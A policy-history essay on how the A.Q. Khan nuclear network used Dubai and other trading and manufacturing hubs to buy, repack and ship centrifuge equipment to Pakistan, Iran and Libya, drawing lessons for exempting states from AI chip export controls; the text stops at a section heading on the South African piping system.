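# Transit, transshipment and brokering hubs in the A.Q. Khan nuclear network, and what they imply for exempting states from AI chip controls

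## What nuclear export controls covered before 2004

The A.Q. Khan network was a loose group of engineers, traders and workshop owners that bought, made and shipped uranium enrichment equipment, first for Pakistan and later for Iran, Libya and North Korea. It operated from the 1970s until 2003. Much of its work took place in hubs, which are countries where a supply network buys, makes, repacks, finances or ships goods whose origin and final user are elsewhere. Several of these hubs had little nuclear industry and weak laws on exporting nuclear equipment, and the international rules of the time did not require much stronger laws.

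The history of nuclear export controls bears on whether governments can safely exempt a state from the rules on a dangerous industry because it lacks that industry, a question they now face again over AI chips. Exemption is attractive because control lists, licensing officers and trained customs staff cost money, and a country that makes no enrichment equipment would seem to have nothing to license.

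Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who learned about uranium enrichment while working in the Netherlands. According to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he started there in May 1972 at a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. In late 1974 the Dutch partner gave him German centrifuge designs to translate and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. The laboratory he founded in 1976 enriched its first uranium in April 1978. By the mid-1980s he was reportedly ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and sales abroad followed. He confessed on television in February 2004. President Musharraf pardoned him, and Pakistan kept him under house arrest.

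The list of companies mattered because an enrichment plant needs so many parts. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter isotope used in reactors and bombs begins to separate from the heavier one. One machine enriches very little, so a plant links thousands. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2005 that 500 of Pakistan's first centrifuges, the P1, could make about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb in a year, so making enough for one bomb a year would take about 2,000. The later P2 enriches more, but each machine has roughly a hundred different components, so a plant with 10,000 machines needs about a million parts. Different factories can make these parts, and many of the tools and metals used to make them have ordinary industrial uses.

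### One shipment, several laws

Dual-use goods have both civilian and weapons uses. For example, an ordinary engineering firm might want a flow-forming machine, which presses metal into thin, seamless tubes, but so might a workshop that makes centrifuge rotors. The end user is the person or body that finally uses the goods. In a hypothetical sale of such a machine, the export papers name a trading company in country D, but the end user is a secret centrifuge workshop in country E.

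| What happens to the machine | Term | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer ships it from country A | Export | A's. The manufacturer needs a licence if the machine is on A's control list |
| The ship calls at a port in B, and the machine stays on board | Transit | B's, if B controls cargo that only passes through |
| A crane in C moves the container to another ship, and the machine never enters C's customs territory | Transshipment | C's, if its controls reach such cargo |
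| The trading company in D imports the machine through customs, then sends it to E | Re-export | D's export law, if D has one. A can rely only on promises it obtained before it granted the licence |
| A dealer in F arranges the sale and never touches the machine | Brokering | F's, if F licenses deals between other countries |

The re-export to E is a diversion, meaning delivery to an end user or for a use other than the one declared or licensed. A diversion could equally happen in C, where transshipment is often done in a free zone, an area where traders can store, repack or process goods under lighter customs rules.

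Most of the laws in the table depend on a list, and a buyer can sometimes find a product just below the listed specification. To cover such cases, some states have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a prohibited end use or the government gives notice of one. In 2003, for example, Germany refused to allow the export of aluminium tubing to North Korea because officials had concluded that it would be made into centrifuge casings, even though the metal was weaker than the grade on the international list (Blackford 2005, *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*).

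Countries B and C are the weak points even when they have suitable laws. Dunne explains in *The Role of Transit and Trans-shipment in Counterproliferation Efforts*, a 2016 guide for the transport industry, that customs officers usually see a full declaration for an import or export but only the carrier's summary manifest for cargo passing through. Neither the sender nor the recipient is likely to have an office in the country, so officers have little else to check the manifest against. Governments accept this because such cargo seems to pose little risk to the country it crosses. Britain has a long-established control system but lets many listed goods pass through without a UK licence, on conditions set out in the Export Control Organisation's *Guidance on transit and transhipment*. It excludes some sensitive goods and destinations. Leaving the port state out of the rules can be a mistake,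 because its port may be the only place where anyone can stop a cargo that left a country with poor controls.

Most of this vocabulary also applies to advanced AI chips, the processors powerful enough at training or running AI models to fall under US export controls. Unlike flow-forming machines, chips also allow remote access, in which a customer in one country uses chips in another through a data centre or cloud service.

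### The treaty and the first list

The oldest of the nuclear rules is Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. As printed in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, it forbids every party to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting rules and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The article bound almost every country, but Pakistan, India and Israel never joined the treaty.

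But the treaty contains no list of equipment, and nobody had the job of checking whether exporters complied. The IAEA inspected nuclear material at its destination. As Blackford points out, the treaty does not require suppliers to refuse any sale. They can sell under safeguards and leave inspectors to catch any misuse, which is of little help when the buyer intends to build a plant that inspectors do not know about.

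Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what equipment the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rule covered. They produced the trigger list, named because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. It covered reactors, fuel fabrication, reprocessing, enrichment and related materials. Buyers outside the treaty had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on them, and not re-export them to another state outside the treaty unless safeguards applied there too (Zangger Committee, 2000). The committee was informal by choice, and its decisions were not binding. Members instead exchanged notes in which they undertook to apply the decisions through their own export laws. By 2000 the committee had 35 members.

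The committee's list lagged behind the technology. It covered enrichment equipment from the start, but the committee did not spell out gas centrifuge equipment in more detail until February 1984, almost six years after Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists

After India's nuclear test of 1974, the main suppliers formed a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which could include France, then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group published its guidelines in 1978, with a trigger list much like the Zangger Committee's, and added the technology for making and using the listed items. This brought centrifuge blueprints of the kind Khan had copied under control, three years after he copied them. According to the group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication of 28 August 2003* (2003), it was inactive from 1978 to 1991, the years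 in which Khan built up his supply lines. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from newly opened archives that the group was incomplete when founded and became a working regime only in the 1990s.

It was revived because Iraq, a treaty member, had bought dual-use goods outside the guidelines and used them to build trigger-list equipment for itself. In 1992 the NSG therefore adopted a second list, which covered dual-use goods. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts it at about 65 items. They include the flow-forming machine, precision machine tools, high-strength aluminium and maraging steel, the metal used for the P2 rotor.

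Suppliers were to apply different tests to the two lists. For trigger-list items, the buyer's country had to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear activities. From 1994 the supplier also had to be satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Dual-use goods had no such fixed requirement. The guidelines in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2003) advised suppliers to refuse a sale where they saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Suppliers were to consider factors such as whether the goods suited their stated use and whether the buyer had a record of clandestine purchasing. They were also to obtain a statement from the end user of how and where the goods would be used. If the buyer's country did not follow the guidelines, they also needed an assurance that nobody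 would pass the goods to a third country without the supplier's consent.

In the imaginary shipment, one licensing officer in country A is responsible for all of this, and has a signed statement from a trading company in country D. If the statement is false, the consent requirement has no effect unless somebody checks on the goods. Blackford cites a finding that, as of 2000, only the United States regularly checked on licensed goods after delivery. Governments also judged risks differently. Russia kept helping to build Iran's Bushehr reactor over the objections of the United States, which believed that Iran wanted a bomb. Members told one another when they refused a dual-use sale, and had agreed to consult the member that refused before approving the same sale themselves. That stopped a buyer from simply moving on to another supplier, provided that supplier was also a member.

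The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 40 members in September 2003, and its guidelines had legal force only where a member wrote them into its own law. South Africa did so for the dual-use list in April 2002, when the Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002) incorporated the list by reference to the IAEA document that contained it. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a handbook on trade controls, still describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group's commitments as political, with no legal effect until a state enacts them.

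### Reporting exports to Vienna

Iraq's secret programme also led to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that a state could sign with the IAEA. Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to report the identity, quantity, date and intended location of each export of trigger-list equipment. Reports are due within sixty days of the end of each quarter, so the IAEA might not learn of a shipment until five months after it left. The importing state has to confirm the details only if the agency asks, and Article 4 bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". A country where containers only changed ships had nothing to report. The export reports did not cover dual-use goods, so the flow-forming machine would not have appeared in them either. The closest provision required states to declare any workshop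 on their territory that made centrifuge rotors.

The protocol was a real advance for states that accepted it, with a binding duty to report, a detailed list and an international body to receive the reports. Few had accepted it in time. Lodding (2004), in *The IAEA's Strengthened Safeguards System Gaining Ground*, counted 38 states with a protocol in force at the start of 2004. Another 45 members of the treaty had not even concluded the basic safeguards agreement it requires. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2003* names 40 states that were applying both agreements, and says the agency could give credible assurance only for such states that they had no undeclared nuclear activity.

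### The states that nobody expected to export

These arrangements rested on the idea that the suppliers were a known set of industrial countries. All Zangger Committee members could supply trigger-list items, and the NSG listed the ability to supply as one factor for admission. Countries without the industry to supply such items therefore belonged to neither group, and they usually had no control list either. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, call the members of the two bodies first-tier suppliers and everyone else second-tier. They observe that as late as 1990 a specialist could argue that second-tier states had only modest goods to offer and were mostly careful about selling them.

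The best argument for concentrating export controls on the established nuclear industry is that they worked there, at least in part. According to Blackford, the traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s, and Iran and Libya might never have needed Khan if they could have bought from those suppliers openly.

These controls worked less well against someone buying parts. The export-control specialist Carlton Thorne, whom Blackford quotes, had warned in 1999 that any country with "a machine tool shop" could supply trigger-list components, as a Malaysian factory soon did. In March 2004 the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2004) concluded that a determined country could now pursue nuclear weapons with only a minimal industrial base. A hub that only handled cargo did not even need a machine shop. The United Arab Emirates, in Blackford's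 words, had "little clear obligation to scrutinize" what crossed its borders until UN Security Council Resolution 1540 extended that duty to every state in April 2004.

The NSG had partly anticipated this problem. Its admission factors counted items in transit as part of a state's ability to supply, and in December 2002 it called on all states to watch for goods crossing their territory on the way to North Korea. But states outside the group had no legal obligation to comply. Membership did not guarantee good control either, since Albright and Hinderstein note that the Khan network also recruited suppliers inside NSG countries. We therefore cannot conclude from the pre-2004 record that bringing a hub into the rules would have been enough to stop the trade there.

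### "Discriminatory"

Many states outside the group did not want to join it, or at least did not accept its authority. Article IV of the treaty promises all parties the peaceful use of nuclear energy "without discrimination" and a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment. Developing countries argued that the NSG, by controlling dual-use goods that the treaty does not mention, had taken back part of that promise without consulting them. Malaysia, a prominent member of the Non-Aligned Movement, was among the critics.

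In its 2003 paper, in the IAEA communication, the NSG admits that outsiders had no part in writing the guidelines. It replies that few treaty members had ever been refused, that nearly all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, and that most NSG members were also importers and had to give the same assurances as other importers. This answers the complaint about access to technology fairly well, but not the complaint about who made the rules. The second complaint was more damaging to export control because the NSG needed outsiders to enforce a list they had not helped to write.

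Admitting them all also risked stalling further improvements, because the NSG decides by consensus and any new member could block a change. One proposal was to let states follow the guidelines first and join later, once they had shown that they could enforce them. The German analyst Harald Müller compared that to taxation without representation and expected it to fail. Blackford thought the proposal useful but shared some of Müller's doubt, writing that many states would not adhere to guidelines they had no say in.

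## Dubai as a purchasing and shipping centre, late 1970s to 1997

The United Arab Emirates, whose main trading city is Dubai, belonged to neither suppliers' group and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1995. By then Khan's associates had been using Dubai for about fifteen years. During the import stage, from the late 1970s, firms there received Western equipment and sent it on to Pakistan. During the export stage, from about 1987, the same circle sold centrifuge technology to other countries, and Iran was the main customer until 1997. Journalists and a Canadian court exposed some of the purchases at the time, but most evidence of the sales comes from investigations a decade or more later.

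### Buying for Pakistan

Khan's buyers did not need a hub at first. In August 1975, according to Laufer, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium contacted a Dutch company to obtain inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Textile mills use them, and centrifuge motors need them to spin at a steady high speed. Douglas Frantz and Catherine Collins, writing for Common Dreams (2007), describe a buying operation that reached hundreds of companies in 20 or more countries, with Pakistani scientists and officers working from embassies while posing as diplomats. In letters from 1978 and 1979, Khan told a friend in Canada about colleagues' trips to Japan, Germany, Britain and Switzerland, and about a German team that had spent five days in Pakistan.

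Direct buying became harder in 1978. That summer a member of parliament asked why a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric was selling Pakistan the same inverter Britain used in its own enrichment project. Khan blamed a German supplier who had lost an order and written to a Labour politician. Ministers then put the inverters under export licensing and decided to refuse Pakistan's application, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of the British file.

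Officials expected Pakistan to place its inverter order elsewhere, so the Department of Industry listed the countries that might supply it. NonPro Archive's *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a list sorted by manufacturing capability and technology. This would help identify other makers of inverters, but it would miss countries whose firms only resold them. Britain raised the matter with other governments in November 1978. Drawing on declassified papers, the National Security Archive judges this to have been "too little, too late". Still, the pressure had some effect, and by the spring of 1979 Khan was complaining in clumsy code that "From everywhere our food is being stopped."

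In *Musharraf's Mess*, Henderson (2004) recalls finding, for a December 1980 *Financial Times* article, that inverters bought in Canada had gone to Khalid Jassim General Trading, a Dubai company. Its director was then in business with Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Pakistan's enrichment project. At the company's offices Henderson saw a large package of infrared thermometers from a New Jersey manufacturer, supposedly for a cement factory in the neighbouring emirate of Sharjah. His inquiries suggested that they would be ideal for measuring the temperature of a spinning centrifuge without touching it.

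Henderson calls Dubai a "cut-out", an intermediary that hides one party to a deal from another. An official in Canada who checked the inverters' destination would have found a general trading company in a busy port, and a textile mill somewhere in the region would have been a believable final customer. Neither Griffin nor Khan's laboratory had to appear on the papers. Pakistan used Kuwait and Sharjah in the same way, and Henderson thinks Pakistan may also have wanted to protect its suppliers from Israeli intelligence. The timing is consistent with tighter European controls pushing the buying through third countries, but "late 1970s" is too imprecise to show that the Dubai route began after the British refusal.

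Griffin may not have broken any law. He told Henderson in 1979 that he had sold Pakistan £800,000 worth of goods, including machine tools, buses and ambulances, and that all the sales were within the regulations. Henderson knew of no illegal export.

Buyers could also begin disguising a purchase in the supplier's own country. In July 1980 two Pakistani officials came to Montreal with a list of inverter parts. Two small electrical shops bought the parts from the manufacturers, and the goods then went in new packaging to Pakistan through the Middle East, according to DNA India, which cites a study of the Canadian court papers. The court fined two men $3,000 each on a minor technical charge. It acquitted a third because hearsay rules kept prosecutors from explaining what the two officials did for Pakistan. Canada was an established nuclear supplier with its own export controls, but the two shops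 were still able to buy the parts.

### An air-conditioning contract

The firm most closely tied to Dubai's later role was SMB, owned by the family of Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan. Its history comes from the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which reports what Tahir told officers after the network was exposed. The family started the company in 1980, and Tahir took it over in 1985, in his mid-twenties, when his father died. He visited Pakistan and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, through which he met Khan and the European middlemen who supplied the laboratory with centrifuge parts. By 2004 SMB dealt mainly in computers.

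Gulf traders commonly sold air conditioners, and the laboratory had a use for them. Khan's letters from 1978 mention a colleague's training in America for the control room of an air-conditioning plant. So Tahir became a supplier to a secret weapons programme without selling anything likely to be on an export control list.

Such a firm could do several jobs for a network while appearing to do ordinary business. It could order from a manufacturer in its own name, so that the manufacturer's government would see a sale to Dubai. It could be the consignee, the party that the shipping papers entitle to collect the cargo. Its warehouse staff could repack the goods in new boxes with new documents, which removed the visible connection to the manufacturer. It could also take the customer's money and pay the suppliers, who then did not need to know who the customer was.

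The evidence for these jobs before 1997 is scattered over several cases, and no known consignment from those years shows one firm doing all of them. Khalid Jassim General Trading was the consignee of the Canadian inverters. Tahir, by his own account, arranged shipping and knew where the money went, and Albright and Hinderstein report that investigators identified him as chief organiser and "money man" for the sales to Iran and Libya. They also describe repackaging in Dubai, but this was for the Libyan order, when consignees in Dubai received parts from a Malaysian factory.

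### Selling to Iran

Pakistan was replacing its P1 centrifuges with the P2, which left Khan with old machines and parts. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) argue that he sold this surplus for profit, and that exports also gave his foreign collaborators more business. Little had to change in Dubai for the network to export. A Dubai address had hidden the customer from supplier governments during the import stage, and it could now also hide Pakistan as the source.

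Iran told the IAEA that it turned to the black market in the mid-1980s after failing to obtain enrichment technology openly. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007), the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization wrote to the prime minister about the purchase on 28 February 1987, and the prime minister endorsed it five days later. The network's offer survives on one handwritten page, which lists a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, and equipment for casting uranium metal, a step in making a bomb. Iran says it took only drawings and some components of two centrifuges from the network. After interviews and its own inquiries into purchases, the IAEA concluded that this account was consistent with its other information.

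Dubai's part in the 1987 deal is less certain. Mishra (2006), in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case*, writes that three Iranian officials met Khan's associates there and agreed on a five-point supply plan, from drawings and a "starter kit" to a conversion facility. The IAEA's head of safeguards told its board that the handwritten page has no dates, names, signatures or addresses (*Implementation of Safeguards in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2005), so it cannot confirm the venue. The claim that the offer was meant as the first of many phases comes from press reports cited by a US ambassador, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*. Tahir dated his own involvement to 1994 or 1995, so there is no good reason to assume that SMB handled the earlier deal.

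An Iraqi intelligence memo of October 1990 records an offer from a man who said he represented Khan. He promised a bomb design and help with enrichment, and said Khan would obtain whatever was needed from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. If the memo is accurate, access to a Dubai trading company had become part of what Khan was selling. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they said never came. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer, and the IAEA had not settled the question when its inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

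### Two containers and two briefcases

Tahir told the police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran. He said he arranged for them to pass through Dubai and continue on a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams. The cash arrived in two briefcases and was kept in an apartment Khan used when he visited Dubai.

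The IAEA investigated the same sale from the Iranian side. It published its findings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) and in reports of the same title from September 2005, November 2005 and February 2006, and published a fuller account in 2007.

| | Tahir's account to the Royal Malaysia Police | What the IAEA found |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | Two containers in 1994 or 1995 | Iranian papers for four shipments in 1994 and 1995. In 2007 the agency dated the deliveries to 1994–1996 |
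| Goods | Used centrifuge units | Parts for 500 P1 centrifuges |
| Route | Pakistan, Dubai, Iran | Iran said the network had stored the parts in another member state, which the agency did not name |
| Payment | About $3 million in cash | No finding |
| Who began it | Khan asked Tahir to ship the goods | Iran said the network made the first approach. The agency could not confirm this |

The sale is therefore well established, but Tahir is the only source for the briefcases. He was a suspect describing his own conduct, and had reason to claim that he merely carried out Khan's requests. But he volunteered the information about a shipment to Iran when the police were mainly asking about Libya, and the outline of his account matches papers that Iran later handed over.

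Some physical evidence supports the description "used". IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on the imported parts, and further tests tended to support Iran's explanation that most of the contamination had come from abroad. That would fit parts from machines retired from an enrichment plant, or at least parts kept near one. But the agency concluded in 2007 that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods, and some of them may have been new. Albright and Hinderstein allow for both possibilities. Laufer says the $3 million paid for P2 components, but the police release doesn't mention any, and the IAEA found no credible evidence that Iran obtained P2 machines or parts from abroad in those years.

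The network used Dubai to settle a customer's complaint as well as to ship goods. Many of the P1 parts Iran received were of poor quality. According to the IAEA, Iran said the network gave it a full set of P2 drawings as compensation at a meeting in Dubai in 1996, and key members of the network confirmed this in interviews.

### What the officials and the carrier could see

The shipment left a country whose government was unlikely to stop it. Khan's laboratory was part of Pakistan's weapons programme, and Laufer notes that programmes under the Ministry of Defence were exempt from normal export controls. Whether anyone above Khan approved the sale is still in dispute. Mishra thinks it inconceivable that nuclear goods could leave such closely guarded sites without official consent, whereas President Musharraf put all the blame on Khan. On either view, no independent licensing officer checked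 the goods between the laboratory and the port. At the import stage, by contrast, a Canadian or British official could examine the order but might see only a buyer in Dubai.

Customs officers in Dubai would have had the carrier's summary manifest. If it named a local trading company as consignee, that was not unusual. The police release calls the operation a transshipment. If the containers instead went through customs to an ordinary warehouse, it was a re-export, and officers would also have received an import declaration. They could have opened the containers in either case, but they had no licence to check the contents against.

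The goods then seem to have been stored for a while. IAEA inspectors visited three locations in the state that Iran had indicated, which Tahir's account suggests was the UAE. They took samples from warehouses and found no trace of nuclear material. The buildings had changed owners and been renovated since the 1990s. The parts had mostly stayed in their original packing, which suggests that the trading firm did little repacking for Iran and that new shipping papers would have been enough.

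For the final leg, the carrier received closed containers and instructions to take them to Iran. It did not need to know that they had come from Pakistan, let alone from Khan's laboratory. An Iranian company owned the ship, so no shipping line from a third country had a chance to ask about the cargo. Tahir did not say whether the company knew what was on board.

In August 2005 the IAEA examined the Iranian customs clearance sheets for the cargo and the original shipping documents, which gave dates but no details of the contents. Iran had already told the agency that, "considering the nature of the items and the deal", nobody had made a detailed list. If inspectors who knew what they were looking for could not learn from these papers what the containers had held, a customs officer in Dubai with a summary manifest and no tip-off had far less chance of finding out.

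Tahir, or whoever handled the papers for him, knew more about the deal than any of these officials. He knew the sender, the customer, both legs of the route and the price. Because payment was in cash in local currency, foreign banks also had no transfer to question.

### Law or convenience

Dubai had much to offer legitimate traders. A deep-water port opened at Jebel Ali in 1979, followed in 1985 by an adjacent free zone where foreigners could own companies outright. Dubai merchants had long resold imported goods to Iran, a short crossing away, so another container bound for an Iranian port attracted no attention. A company's name did not have to reveal who was behind it, but Henderson was still able to connect Khalid Jassim General Trading to Griffin and walk into its offices. The UAE also had no law on strategic goods until 2007.

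Sending containers between Pakistan and Iran through Dubai was useful because it split one suspicious sale into two that looked ordinary, with a private firm in the middle that could collect the money. Geography does not explain much, since the two countries share a land border and the detour made the journey longer. The free zone cannot explain why the trade began, because the Canadian inverters passed through Dubai about five years before it opened. Tahir's account of the Iranian shipment does not mention a free zone.

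Dubai seems to have attracted the network because it had trading firms that would handle almost anything and already knew the right people. Griffin's business partner ran the company that received the inverters. Tahir met Khan by selling him air conditioners. Weak law does not explain why the network centred on Dubai rather than Sharjah, which belongs to the same federation and had no strategic goods law either. Buyers also found willing shops in Montreal, under a much stricter government.

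The law matters more in explaining why the network could stay in Dubai. The Montreal purchases led to arrests and a trial, though the fines were trivial. Khan's associates were still sending centrifuges through Dubai fourteen years after Henderson named the Dubai company in a leading newspaper in 1980. Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, according to Albright and Hinderstein. A warning from them could have led Dubai customs to the right containers, but without a law on such goods, it was unclear what offence Tahir would have committed by sending the goods on.

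Up to 1997, convenience is a better explanation of why the network came to Dubai than the lack of an export control law. The lack of a law is a fair explanation of why the network stayed after it was exposed. Neither conclusion is firm. The only known consignments are the few that reporters, prosecutors or Tahir himself revealed, and the UAE's law did not change during the period, so we cannot tell whether a change would have made the traders move.

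## Libya's order and the division of work among countries, 1997 to 2001

Libya had originally ordered some of the centrifuge equipment that Iran received from the network, according to the IAEA's 2008 overview of Libya's secret programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*. In January 1984 Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who declined because Libya lacked the trained people to use it. Meetings between 1989 and January 1991 led to an agreement, and Libya received some drawings and components. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later saw and received some of it.

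In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its programme and went back to the network. Tahir told Malaysian investigators that he and Khan met the head of the Libyan programme, Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, in Istanbul in 1997, where the Libyans asked for centrifuges. The press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) mentions later meetings in Casablanca and Dubai, the last in about 2002.

### From 20 machines to 10,000

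The first delivery, in 1997, was 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and components for another 200. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), one supplier state, evidently Pakistan, provided the 20 centrifuges and most of the parts for the other 200, but not the aluminium rotors and magnets. Khan either could not or did not want to supply these from Pakistan, so even for this small order the network had to find parts elsewhere. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, summarising a study by Albright's institute, reports that a company in Malaysia made the rotors.

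Libya made slow progress with these machines. It had successfully tested a single P1 by October 2000 and then began installing three cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) of 9, 19 and 64 machines. All three were still unfinished in April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons.

Libya's orders grew much faster than its skills. In September 2000 it received two P2 centrifuges from Pakistan as samples, one of them without the coating that protects the metal from uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas used in enrichment. Libya then ordered 5,000 P2s and later raised the number to 10,000. It also ordered the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems to run them. It sought 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and received about two. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year.

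Each centrifuge in the order had roughly 100 components, so doubling the order from 5,000 machines to 10,000 raised the number of parts from 500,000 to a million. The 220 machines of 1997 would have needed only about 22,000 parts, if a P1 has a similar number of components. These totals are probably low, because they count each component only once per machine. Albright and Hinderstein thought the network could have assembled the plant in four or five years. To make a million parts in four years, its workshops would have had to finish about a thousand every working day.

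Khan could not meet such an order from stock. The 20 complete P1s were surplus, like many of those sold to Iran, but Pakistan was using its P2s, and few of them left the country. Nobody sold finished P2s on the open market. Libya could not take drawings and samples and build the rest itself, as Iran was trying to do, because it lacked the engineers and factories. Albright and Hinderstein add that Pakistan's own programme still relied on foreign spare parts and materials. The network therefore decided to have the centrifuges made outside Pakistan. Daniel Salisbury, in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), sees this greater use of private industry as the main difference between the Libyan deal and the earlier sales to Iran and North Korea. He also repeats an anecdote from George Tenet, then head of the CIA, who believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million, while the Libyans said they thought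 the price was $200 million.

The date of Libya's big order is less clear. Albright and Hinderstein put it in the late 1990s, whereas the IAEA puts it after the samples arrived in September 2000. The IAEA's date is probably better, because the agency interviewed Libyan scientists and members of the network and saw payment and shipping papers. But work on the plant's piping began in South Africa early in 2000, so the network must have expected a large order before Libya placed it.

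### Who did what

Inspectors in Libya found evidence of about half a dozen main workshops. The network chose each one for the materials and machines a particular component required. A workshop imported the metal or subcomponents, made its part and sent it to Dubai with a false end-user certificate. Tahir's associates then repacked the goods and shipped them to Libya. No workshop needed to see a whole centrifuge. Tahir said some suppliers suspected the purpose and others did not, because many of the parts resembled those used in oil drilling or water treatment.

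The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or individuals made or shipped equipment for the order. The table covers all of them except Japan and Liechtenstein. The table's membership dates come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants*, which gives only the year each state joined. Tahir or prosecutors named most of the people in the table, and some of them denied the accusations.

| Country | Part in the order | Firm or person named | Enrichment industry in about 2000 | In the NSG by the end of 2001 |
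|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | P1 machines and parts, two P2 samples, designs | Khan's laboratory | Yes, military | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Ordering, payment, repacking, shipping | Tahir; Gulf Technical Industries | No | No |
| Turkey | Motors, frequency converters, ring magnets | Gunas Jireh; Selim Alguadis | No | Yes, since 2000 |
| South Africa | Piping system; failed attempt at rotors | Tradefin; Krisch Engineering | No, closed in the 1990s | Yes, since 1995 |
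| Switzerland | Valves; materials bought from European firms | Friedrich Tinner | No | Yes, since 1978 |
| Germany | A German engineer who allegedly arranged the South African contracts from Switzerland | Gotthard Lerch | Yes | Yes, since 1974 |
| Spain | Lathe and training for the workshop in Libya | Peter Griffin, as middleman | No | Yes, since 1988 |
| Italy | Furnace for the workshop in Libya | Peter Griffin, as middleman | No | Yes, since 1978 |
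| Singapore | Aluminium for the Malaysian factory | Bikar Metal, a German subsidiary | No | No |
| South Korea | On the IAEA's list, which gives no details | None | No | Yes, since 1995 |
| Malaysia | Aluminium parts for the P2 | SCOPE | No | No |

A supplier could contribute without running a factory for the network, as Friedrich Tinner did in Switzerland. According to Tahir, Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. He prepared safety valves and other parts, had several European companies make more, and arranged for the goods to reach Dubai without holding any stock himself. Prosecutors eventually charged him and his two sons with aiding an illegal nuclear weapons programme (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, *Charges filed in the Tinner case*).

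### Motors and converters from Turkey

Libya needed frequency converters for its centrifuge motors. In 1978 Britain had moved to stop the sale of the same kind of device, inverters, to Pakistan. More than twenty years later, the network avoided ordering complete converters from a leading manufacturer. Instead, workshops in Turkey imported subcomponents from Europe and elsewhere and assembled the converters, motors and ring magnets.

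This arrangement made the transaction in each country look ordinary. Officials in a European country might see an order for electrical parts from a Turkish engineering firm, if the parts needed a licence at all. Turkish officials might see electrical equipment going to a customer in Dubai, with a matching certificate. The converter became recognisable as a centrifuge item only in Turkey, so Turkish export control was the best chance of stopping it.

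Tahir named two Turkish suppliers. Gunas Jireh, who had worked for Siemens, supplied aluminium castings and a dynamo. Selim Alguadis, an engineer said to have known Khan since the 1980s, supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. According to the police release, the governments concerned and some of the companies did not know what the goods were really for.

Turkey joined the NSG in 2000, the year the IAEA believes Libya placed its large order. Membership did not end the supply. P2 components began to reach Libya in large quantities in December 2002, and Business Recorder reports that a shipment of nuclear machinery from Turkey arrived as late as March 2004, after Libya renounced its programme. But a new member needs time to train its licensing and customs officers, so Turkey's record is not strong evidence against the NSG's controls.

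In 2001 Tahir also planned to make centrifuge components in Turkey with Jireh, but he changed his mind and took the work to Malaysia. The police release gives no reason for the change, so it isn't good evidence that the network avoided NSG members. Tahir may have wanted to escape Turkey's new obligations, but he had also married a Malaysian in 1998 and had permanent residency in Malaysia, which could explain the choice just as well. His Turkish suppliers continued to send electrical equipment.

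### The piping system at Tradefin

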